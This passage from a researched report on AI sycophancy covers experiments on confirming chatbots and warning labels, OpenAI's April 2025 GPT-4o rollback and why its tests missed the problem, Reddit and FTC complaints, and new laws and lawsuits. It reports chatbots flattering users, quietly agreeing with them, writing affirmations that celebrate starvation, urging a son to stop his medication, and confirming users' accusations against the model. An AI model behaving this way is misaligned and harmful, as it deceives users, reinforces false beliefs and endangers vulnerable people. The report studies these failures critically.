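The experiment used this puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The researchers recruited 557 people to discover a rule with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everybody began with 2, 4, 6, and the chatbot's instructions determined what came next. For someone who had proposed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 and a disconfirming one 2, 8, 14, both of which obey the true rule.

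| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming examples | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming examples | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. This was no lower than the rate for the ordinary assistant, which only left out examples that would have challenged participants' ideas.

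People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary assistant. More of them dropped out before the end (16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), which may slightly inflate their success rate but can't explain a fivefold gap. Participants with the confirming chatbot became more confident even when they had the wrong rule.

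However, the difference in discovery between confirming and disconfirming examples was not statistically significant (p = .143). Surprisingly, random sequences also worked much better than ones chosen to contradict the participant. This may be because a contradicting sequence could still fit another rule that was too narrow. For example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps. Random sequences probably broke several false patterns at once.

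Batista and Griffiths suggest that, apart from any effect of training on human ratings, the ordinary assistant may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. The puzzle was abstract, and nothing depended on the answer. The experiment supports the model's account of how selected evidence affects confidence, but participants did not rate how objective the chatbot was, so the part about users trusting the source remains an assumption.

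Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion about longer conversations. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which a user proposes a hunch, hears it affirmed, and returns with a bolder version. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can fall into what the researchers call "delusional spiraling".

### What people mean by "objective"

This assumes that people who call a chatbot objective mean that its answers don't depend on whose side it is on. They may mean something looser, for example that it was fair to them, calm or useful. One participant in the quarrel experiments wrote of "helpful guidance free from bias" and also said that the AI's answers gave "hope and support". Another found a response both validating and objective. The instructions for labelling these texts were just as broad, counting "fair" and "balanced" as well as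 "unbiased".

In the quarrel experiments, people rated the supportive adviser higher for quality and trust but about the same for objectivity, so they seem to have distinguished being objective from being good to some extent. The similar averages could also hide opposite reactions. Some people may have rated the supportive adviser as more objective because they liked it, and others as less objective because they had noticed that it took their side.

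The loose reading fits the political experiments better. People call a referee "biased" for ruling against them, and a participant who had just been contradicted about abortion for several minutes may have used the word to complain. That would explain the harsh ratings of the disagreeing chatbots. It explains less well why people became more certain of their opinions after talking to the agreeing ones, since a user who thought "it's only taking my side" would have had little reason to. Still, people can be swayed by a source they distrust, as the experiment with human and AI labels showed.

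Researchers could separate the two meanings of "objective" by asking users what the chatbot would have told the other person in the quarrel, or a voter on the other side, rather than whether it was objective. Someone who uses the word to mean "kind and sensible" can answer that the chatbot would have backed the other person too. Someone who has mistaken agreement for an independent judgement will expect it to have told the other person that they were wrong.

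## What happens when users are warned

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a plain warning stops agreeable chatbots from influencing people. A warning should work if people are influenced only because they don't notice the agreement. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o.

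The design follows the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. For eight rounds, the model treated whatever the user had done in a conflict as reasonable and justified. The conflicts involved relationship boundaries, meddling in someone else's business, leaving someone out, or making someone uncomfortable. Every user talked to the same sycophantic model, and only the banner above the chat differed.

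One group saw no banner, and another saw one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group's banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning, followed by a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and answered Cheng and colleagues' questions about being in the right and repairing the conflict.

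### What the banners changed

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, but the two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot.

| Measure | Sycophancy warning | Warning that added the harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
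| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The figures are Cohen's d, the difference from the group without a banner, measured in standard deviations. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data. The four effects on perception are statistically significant for both warnings, but the effects on feeling in the right and willingness to repair are not.

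Even the largest effect, a drop in trust, is small (d = −0.18). If one person who saw the warning and one who saw no banner were picked at random, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Neither warning detectably changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

### How much benefit the study rules out

A non-significant result does not prove that a warning is useless. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues set d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit if even the most favourable end of its confidence interval fell short of 0.15, and that it had worked if the whole interval lay on the helpful side of zero. Any other result would leave the question open.

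By this rule, most of the important results are still uncertain. A helpful warning should make people feel less in the right, and the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20, both past the limit. On willingness to repair, the shorter warning could have helped by as much as 0.17. The longer warning and the basic banner met the rule for no meaningful benefit on repair, with intervals ending at 0.09 and 0.14. The data therefore support the abstract's limited claim that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence, but the paper's title goes further than the data.

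The study does not establish that the warnings changed perceptions more than they changed influence. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but chance could easily produce the 0.03 difference between them. The contrast between moral trust and willingness to repair is more convincing, though the researchers report no direct test of it.

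Any benefit the study missed is probably modest. If people's ratings of whether they were in the right have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be ordinary for a seven-point scale, a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations would equal 0.3 points. That is less than a third of the 1.04-point gap between supportive and disapproving chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live chat.

But the chatbot's effect, which the warning was meant to remove, may have been smaller than that. All the participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot and rated how right they felt only afterward, so nobody knows how much the chatbot had raised their ratings. A perfect warning would return people to the opinion they started with, and people who describe their own quarrels often start out thinking they were mostly right.

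### Sycophancy blindness

*Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness* (Ye, Kraut and Rathje, 2026) tested two other kinds of warning. One experiment, with 940 people, used a written warning, and the other, with 650, used a video of the AI validating both sides of a conflict. The video lets viewers see for themselves that the AI's support depends on who is asking, while a banner can only tell them so.

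In the pooled results, warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.23 (Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d in samples this large), about twice the banners' effect, but had almost no effect on how much attitudes changed (−0.04). These results are therefore better evidence than the banner study that warnings can improve recognition without reducing influence. Still, even if the researchers divided all 1,590 participants evenly between warned and unwarned groups, the margin of error would be around 0.10, so the warnings could have reduced attitude change by as much as 0.14.

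The researchers use the term "sycophancy blindness" for users seeing less sycophancy in their own conversations than outside annotators do. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who worked on problems with chatbots and found that most could not detect excessive sycophancy. The sample is tiny, but the task was different from a quarrel or a political discussion, so the blindness is less likely to be limited to subjects people feel strongly about.

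Psychologists have seen this gap before, when bystanders noticed insincerity that its targets missed. Annotators aren't necessarily right, though. They have no pride at stake, but they also don't know the user's circumstances, and because their job is to look for sycophancy, they may see it in support that the user deserved. To tell whether the user or the annotator is right, a researcher would have to check whether the assistant would also have supported the other party in the dispute.

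The word "blindness" suggests the strong form of the hypothesis, but the weak form would produce the same gap, because users who notice the agreement and think they deserved it will also rate the chatbot low on sycophancy.

### Why knowing may not help

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered judgement of a chatbot, while its influence may come from making them feel understood. Their results fit this, since the warnings lowered trust but did not reduce how understood people felt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, users preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood. Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion also resembles Chan and Sengupta's explanation of why flattery still works on shoppers who recognise it as insincere.

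Other experiments count against the idea that people believe a sycophantic chatbot because they feel understood. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies were just as persuasive without warmth. Rathje and colleagues found that validation explained why people enjoyed political conversations with a chatbot, but not why they changed their opinions. Feeling understood may therefore better explain why people return to a sycophantic chatbot than why they believe it.

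*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a similar split in spoken conversations with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. People whose conversations contained sycophancy felt better, thought the AI was more on their side and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more than other people's. This is only a correlation, and between 87% and 98% of the conversations in each group counted as sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. Still, the finding is a reason not to measure a chatbot's influence by asking users how persuasive it was.

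People may also accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. They can then believe a banner addressed to everyone without applying it to themselves. Some participants must have applied the warning to themselves, because their ratings of how objective the chatbot had been in their own conversations fell, but the drop was small enough that most participants may not have done so.

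The banner's wording suggests another explanation. It warned that the chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong", so users who are sure they are right can believe the warning and still conclude that it doesn't apply to them. The young man in Sun and Wang's experiment who credited his own good points would have learned nothing new from a banner. This explanation also predicts the results, because someone who thinks "it would have agreed with me anyway, but I was right" should rate the chatbot as less objective but not change their mind about the quarrel.

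Researchers could ask warned users what an unbiased adviser would have told them. If most users say the adviser would have told them the same thing, they have accepted the warning and still believe that they earned the assistant's agreement.

The word "may" also weakens the warning. If an assistant agrees automatically only some of the time, its agreement is still some evidence, though weak, so a careful user who reads that a chatbot "may agree" could reasonably become a little more confident. In the experiment the chatbot always agreed, so its agreement should not have made users any more confident. These increases in confidence can also add up, as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a model of delusional spiraling.

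Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label may make people feel they understand how the system works. They cite research in which that feeling made people rely more on AI advice, which would offset some of a warning's benefit.

### Warnings that did reduce influence

Warnings seem to work much better against a chatbot that argues with its users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using a chatbot instructed to change each participant's mind about a political question. The chatbot argued against the participant's stated view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Beforehand, some participants read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

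The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this worked no better than the general warning. This is some evidence against the idea that the sycophancy banners failed because they were too general.

Orchinik and Rand's warnings greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, but people's trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. This is nearly the reverse of what the banner study found. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in the particular chatbot, but a change in trust is evidently a poor guide to whether a warning has worked.

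Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). They had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a campaign's chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and 13.1 points with a prominent label marking it as AI. Almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI; 98 to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said so. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive goal, and moved only 6.3 points.

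People's dislike of being contradicted can't fully explain why warnings work here, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that disclosing the instructions worked differently on people who already favoured the policy. That dislike may still play a part. A warning gives someone who disagrees with a chatbot a reason to hold on to the objections they already have, but a user who hears that they behaved well towards a flatmate has no objection to hold on to.

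Users may resist more when a warning reveals a motive. In the campaign study, participants learned that the campaign wanted something from them and had told the chatbot to hide it, whereas the sycophancy banners described a habit without giving a reason for it. Students in Williams and colleagues' flossing experiment also resisted most when the sponsor had something to sell.

However, in the same researchers' Teach for America experiment, a lesson nearly removed an effect without exposing any seller. The lesson described the exact influence students were about to encounter and made them much more suspicious that the question was meant to persuade them. The sycophancy banners, by contrast, changed perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

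The students also had less to undo. Once they saw the question as an attempt to influence them, they had no particular reason to ask the charity for information. People who discount a chatbot's support still remember the quarrel from their own side, and they have eight rounds of arguments for why they were right, which they can find convincing even if they distrust the chatbot.

The difference in strength may explain a good deal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure raised people's awareness of persuasion by 0.49 standard deviations and reduced persuasion by 0.25, about half as much. If the sycophancy banners worked in the same proportion, their effects on perception of 0.11 to 0.18 would reduce influence by only 0.06 to 0.09. The banners' measured effects on feeling in the right were 0.08 and 0.09. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things, but it shows that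 the banner results could occur even if sycophancy isn't especially resistant to warnings. Ye, Kraut and Rathje's results are harder to explain this way. The same proportion would give an effect of nearly 0.12, half their effect on objectivity, but they found 0.04.

Warnings might also work better if they came at the moment of influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of about 150 people that tested ways to protect users from manipulative conversational tactics. One method, showing alerts during the conversation, made people comply less often, but they did not flag more manipulation or report being more aware of it. People can recognise an influence and still give in to it, and if this result holds up in larger studies, they can also resist one they haven't recognised.

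*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) proposes detecting harmful sycophancy as it occurs, so that a system could alert the user to a particular response. The alert could point out, for example, that the assistant has not considered the flatmate's side of an argument. This would help even users who are convinced they earned the agreement, because it would give them something new to think about. The detector would need to be accurate, since false alarms would lead people to distrust support they deserved.

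### What the laws require

Most laws that rely on disclosure require something like the basic banner. California's governor approved SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), in October 2025. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a companion chatbot was human, its operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it is artificial. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

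The law also requires operators to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists two more provisions: a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors, and a right for individuals to sue for at least $1,000.

None of these notices includes a warning that the chatbot tends to agree with users, and the basic banner had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The notice can still serve its purpose, which is to stop people from mistaking a program for a person, but it can't be expected to protect them from sycophancy.

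New York and the European Union have similar rules. New York's first law on AI companions, dating from May 2025 and summarised in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their ineffective label on Article 50.

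New York's newer law, S9051B, bans certain chatbot features for minors, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite it, along with SB 243, as an example of legislators' interest in warning labels. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of banned feature, including features that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Operators must check users' ages before providing such features to anyone.

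The law applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This probably includes general assistants as well as companions. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and it also exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools if they can't respond on other topics. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

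A ban has the advantage of not relying on teenagers to recognise and resist sycophancy. But the law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy". Praise is easy to find in a transcript, though a court would have to decide whether telling a 12-year-old that an essay opens well counts as flattery. Quiet agreement is harder to prove, because a transcript doesn't show what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view.

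In September 2026, California adopted a law that gives outsiders more opportunity to look for such problems. According to Levy, chatbot developers must examine how their products could harm children, document their efforts to remove those dangers and let an outside auditor check that they comply. New York's law lets the attorney general act "upon complaint or otherwise" and requires a website where the public can report violations. An investigation that starts with a report there depends on a child or parent having noticed the sycophancy.

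## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what user complaints can catch

Users noticed the best-known case of AI sycophancy within days. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. People posted examples of it praising them extravagantly and encouraging things it should have questioned. By April 29, OpenAI had gone back to an earlier version.

OpenAI first published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2 it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and the checks that failed.

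### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Giving one signal more weight reduces the influence of the others.

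The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data are a likely but unproven contributor.

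Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are scored tests on prepared sets of prompts, and the results "generally looked good". It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old model. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had not told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The release process also did not include any test for sycophancy.

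OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease, and it went with the results. It later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was favoring automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, pointing out that models often feel odd during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them.

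The testers' job was to examine how the model behaved, and some of them noticed a change in its manner. We would expect this if tone is easier to notice than accommodation, but a company's summary of what a few employees felt is weak evidence.

### From release to rollback

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

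It is hard to say how much of this the complaints achieved, because OpenAI lists user feedback as only one of the things it was watching. But the complaints were certainly loud. Willison wrote on April 30 that the episode had been a big story and that several journalists had already contacted him about it, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up".

Users caught a flaw that the company's tests had missed, partly because ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users far outnumbered those in any A/B test and brought it problems that no tester would have thought of. A/B tests also measure averages, which can look fine when most people are slightly pleased with a model and a few are alarmed by it. A single screenshot of an assistant encouraging something dangerous, however, is enough to show that something is wrong. Users can also explain what the problem is in a complaint, which they can't do with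 a thumbs-down.

Users noticed the change partly because it was sudden. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected people to find it fairly subtle, but anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the new responses with the old ones. If the same shift had taken a year, few people would have had a clear baseline.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It would also let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. In its first statement, it had already said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities.

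The volunteers and the expert testers can only report what they notice, so they are most useful for catching noticeable failures like the April 2025 update. Letting users choose a personality mainly changes the assistant's manner, and a blunt assistant can still agree too much.

### What people complained about

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a poster on OpenAI's forum objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and wrote that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. The poster recognised this flattery as manipulation.

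Other reports were about agreement. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, users noticed that ChatGPT "weirdly agreed" with them even on subjects where an assistant should push back. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI wrote that the update had pleased users by flattering them and also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

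The complaints went well beyond praise, but the agreement that users reported was of a kind almost anyone would see was wrong. The person who feigned the eating disorder was testing the model and knew in advance what a good answer would be.

None of these examples resembles the flat-toned assistant that stopped listing the benefits of driverless cars. Perhaps the update made little difference to how GPT-4o handled such questions, or perhaps it did and nobody noticed. Journalists also tend to pick vivid examples, so they would be unlikely to report a slightly one-sided paragraph about sensor faults.

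### How Reddit users spot sycophancy

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, give a broader picture of what users notice. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 keywords taken from research on sycophancy. They found 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025, and read the relevant ones for common themes. The paper's quotations are paraphrased to protect users' privacy.

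Users often recognised sycophancy by its wording. They pointed to openings such as "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Excellent", exaggerated claims about how smart their ideas were, and closing offers such as "Would you like me to...". One user, tired of hearing that a programming question showed rare understanding, wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question".

Some went further and tested the assistant. A start-up founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others posed as a different person, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or reworded a question and asked it again. One commenter had noticed that ChatGPT gives a balanced answer if you ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, but strongly discourages you from ever eating them again if you say you felt unwell after eating one and ask whether they are an allergen.

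These tests can expose quiet agreement because they depend on what the assistant says, not how it says it. Rewording a question is a rough version of the both-sides test, in which a researcher gives a model the same dispute from each party's point of view. But testing takes effort, and people seldom plant an error in their own business plan unless they already doubt that the assistant will object. The study doesn't show what first made these users doubtful. Flattery is a plausible cause, and if so, users would run fewer tests on an assistant that never flattered them.

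Tests that users devise themselves can also mislead. The start-up founder switched to Grok, another assistant, after it called an offensive joke rude. That reply shows a different manner, but not that Grok would have criticised the business plan. Another user complained that ChatGPT contradicted itself about dentistry, cars and current events, and concluded that it was built to agree. It may have been, but language models also give inconsistent answers for other reasons.

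Memory is no more reliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as too agreeable. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account, in which the sycophantic version came out in late April and was gone by May. The user may have meant an earlier version from April, and later versions may have got worse, but no one can check without a record of the old answers.

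Users who noticed the flattery responded in different ways. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions. Some users told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, an instruction aimed at the substance of its answers. One changed "You are" to "Be" in the instructions and was pleased that the assistant now sounded like a robot. But Sun and Wang's neutral adapting assistant sounded like a technical report and still agreed with everybody, so users who judge a fix by the assistant's tone may not notice that it still agrees with them.

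Another commenter ignored the compliments: "My eyes automatically jump to where the actual content starts." This habit is sensible and probably works well against flattery, but it doesn't help with stance accommodation, which occurs in the content itself.

### Why some users welcome it

Many people on the forum suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged and paying. One compared it to the design of social media. Shoppers make the same kind of inference about salespeople, and chatbot users can evidently do so too, at least once they have noticed something to explain.

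But users who noticed sycophancy did not always object to it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed negative ones. The estimates come from counting words that appear in a list of emotional terms. This method can't detect sarcasm or identify exactly what a person is pleased about, so the estimates show at most that both reactions were common.

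Users who welcomed ChatGPT's validation were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. They wrote that it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives. One commenter compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Another, who claimed to work in mental health, thought GPT-4o offered something better than simple flattery because it told people that asking for help had taken courage.

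Some of this may not be sycophancy. Asking for help often takes courage, and a response that says so can be both kind and accurate. But other users found the validation harmful. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, but gave it up after realising that ChatGPT praised everyone's ideas. The paper paraphrases this user as writing, "I can't tell what's real anymore."

### The people who don't post

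The Reddit study included only people who posted in discussions that matched its keywords. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and keener on technology than most people. The main problem, though, is that someone who never suspected the assistant of accommodating them has nothing to post about it, and a larger sample of the general public would not solve that. We would see a forum full of complaints about compliments if quiet agreement were rare, but also if it were everywhere and people took it for sound judgement.

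The number of complaints depends on four things:

complaints = conversations × share affected × share of those noticed × share of those reported

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 1% of a million conversations and quietly agrees in another 10%. Users notice the flattery half the time and the quiet agreement 1% of the time, and 2% of those who notice either one complain. The developer then trains the assistant to give fewer compliments, which halves the flattery but doubles the quiet agreement.

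| Invented figures | Conversations affected | Noticed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, before | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Quiet agreement, before | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| **Total, before** | **110,000** | **6,000** | **120** |
| Flattery, after | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Quiet agreement, after | 200,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| **Total, after** | **205,000** | **4,500** | **90** |

Complaints fall by a quarter, and the developer congratulates itself. Meanwhile, the number of affected conversations has risen by 86%.

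A flattering conversation is fifty times as likely to produce a complaint as a quietly agreeable one (1 in 100 against 1 in 5,000). Once flattery has halved, quiet agreement would have to spread from 10% of conversations to 35% before complaints returned to their old level.

Whether to believe this depends on the 1% figure for how often users notice quiet agreement. With the other figures unchanged, total complaints fall only if that rate is below 2.5%. At 25%, complaints would rise from 600 to 1,050, and the developer would get a clear warning. Sun and Wang's experiment can't settle which rate is closer, because they asked participants directly whether the assistant had adjusted its opinions, while ordinary users have to think of the question themselves.

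In one respect, the example overstates how well complaints catch quiet agreement. It assumes that people who notice gushing praise or quiet agreement are equally ready to report either one, but gushing praise is more likely to annoy them.

Complaints can also rise when the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. If a newspaper article taught people to look for quiet agreement and they noticed it 3% of the time instead of 1%, complaints about it would triple from 20 to 60. Something like this presumably happened in late April 2025, when people who had read about ChatGPT's flattery went looking for more of it. Complaints can still signal a problem, but their number is a poor measure of how bad the behaviour was.

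Sorting complaints by type would help developers see that something was wrong. In the example, complaints about flattery fall from 100 to 50, while complaints about quiet agreement double from 20 to 40. This only works if users describe what changed in the answer instead of just calling the assistant a suck-up.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

American consumers can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the FTC's database for law enforcement held about 200 complaints about major AI companies. An FTC spokesperson said the agency does not respond to individual complaints but uses them to decide where to direct its investigations.

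Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* reports 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, when about 700 million people used it every week, or about one complaint for every 7.5 million weekly users. Many of the complaints that FedScoop (2025) published concern subscriptions, usage limits and lost data. The outlets could not verify any of the complaints, and some come from people in obvious distress, so they are evidence of what people report, not of what ChatGPT did.

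One user in Washington State complained about a conversation on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. Over 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, ChatGPT repeatedly told the user that they were not hallucinating and that their reasoning was sound. It then said that these assurances might themselves have been hallucinations. The complaint is mostly about this reversal. If ChatGPT had kept agreeing, it might have done more harm, and the user might never have filed a complaint.

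In another complaint, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son to stop taking his medication and saying that his parents were dangerous. Relatives can report what the user cannot see, but they usually do so only after the user's behaviour has changed enough to frighten them.

In the complaint that comes closest to describing quiet influence, a user accuses ChatGPT of "covert interest-driven framing" while presenting itself as objective, and says such answers reinforce existing biases. But the user's example is a dramatic reply about how every source of identity is also a system of control. ChatGPT wrote it when the user asked for one important thing they didn't know, and it doesn't seem to flatter anyone's opinion.

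Some complainants cite ChatGPT's confessions as evidence. One wrote that three versions of the model had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole the user's ideas. Others wrote that it had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings or to being programmed to deceive people. Nobody can be sure what happened without seeing the conversations, but an assistant that tends to agree with users will also tend to agree when they accuse it of something. If that happened here, these people took the assistant's agreement as proof and sent the government examples of sycophancy without recognising it.

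Complaints also conflict. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, people asked the FTC to intervene because they had lost the older model. One wrote that GPT-5 had "significantly degraded in empathy" and described physical symptoms after the change. A company that only tries to keep complaints down could end up with an assistant that is agreeable enough not to seem cold, but not so agreeable that users object.

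### State attorneys general

On December 9, 2025, a coalition of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asking them to take complaints about sycophancy more seriously. The coalition wanted commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

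They asked the companies to set up clear channels for complaints, including anonymous ones, and to test that the channels work. They also asked the companies to sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics. These requests closely follow a brief by three former federal officials that Georgetown Law (2025) had published a month earlier. Published figures would let outsiders compare companies, although a company might have the most complaints only because its users are the most observant.

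The letter also includes demands that don't rely on users noticing anything, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. Another demand is that companies notify users exposed to harmful sycophantic outputs, which would require the companies to find those outputs themselves.

The attorneys general took part of their definition of sycophancy from OpenAI's account of the April update, including the phrases "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". The definition also mentions "overly flattering or agreeable" responses in general, but most of its examples come from a failure that millions of people could see. A company that used the definition to sort complaints might have no obvious category for an assistant that calmly leaves out the other side.

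Since then, the states have moved from letters to legal action. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. Florida sued the company the same month, and Clay Calvert thought in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that the suit would likely give other plaintiffs a playbook. On October 14, eight more states sued in their own courts, including five that had signed the December letter.

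AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight suits rest on state consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust. The alleged abuses include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

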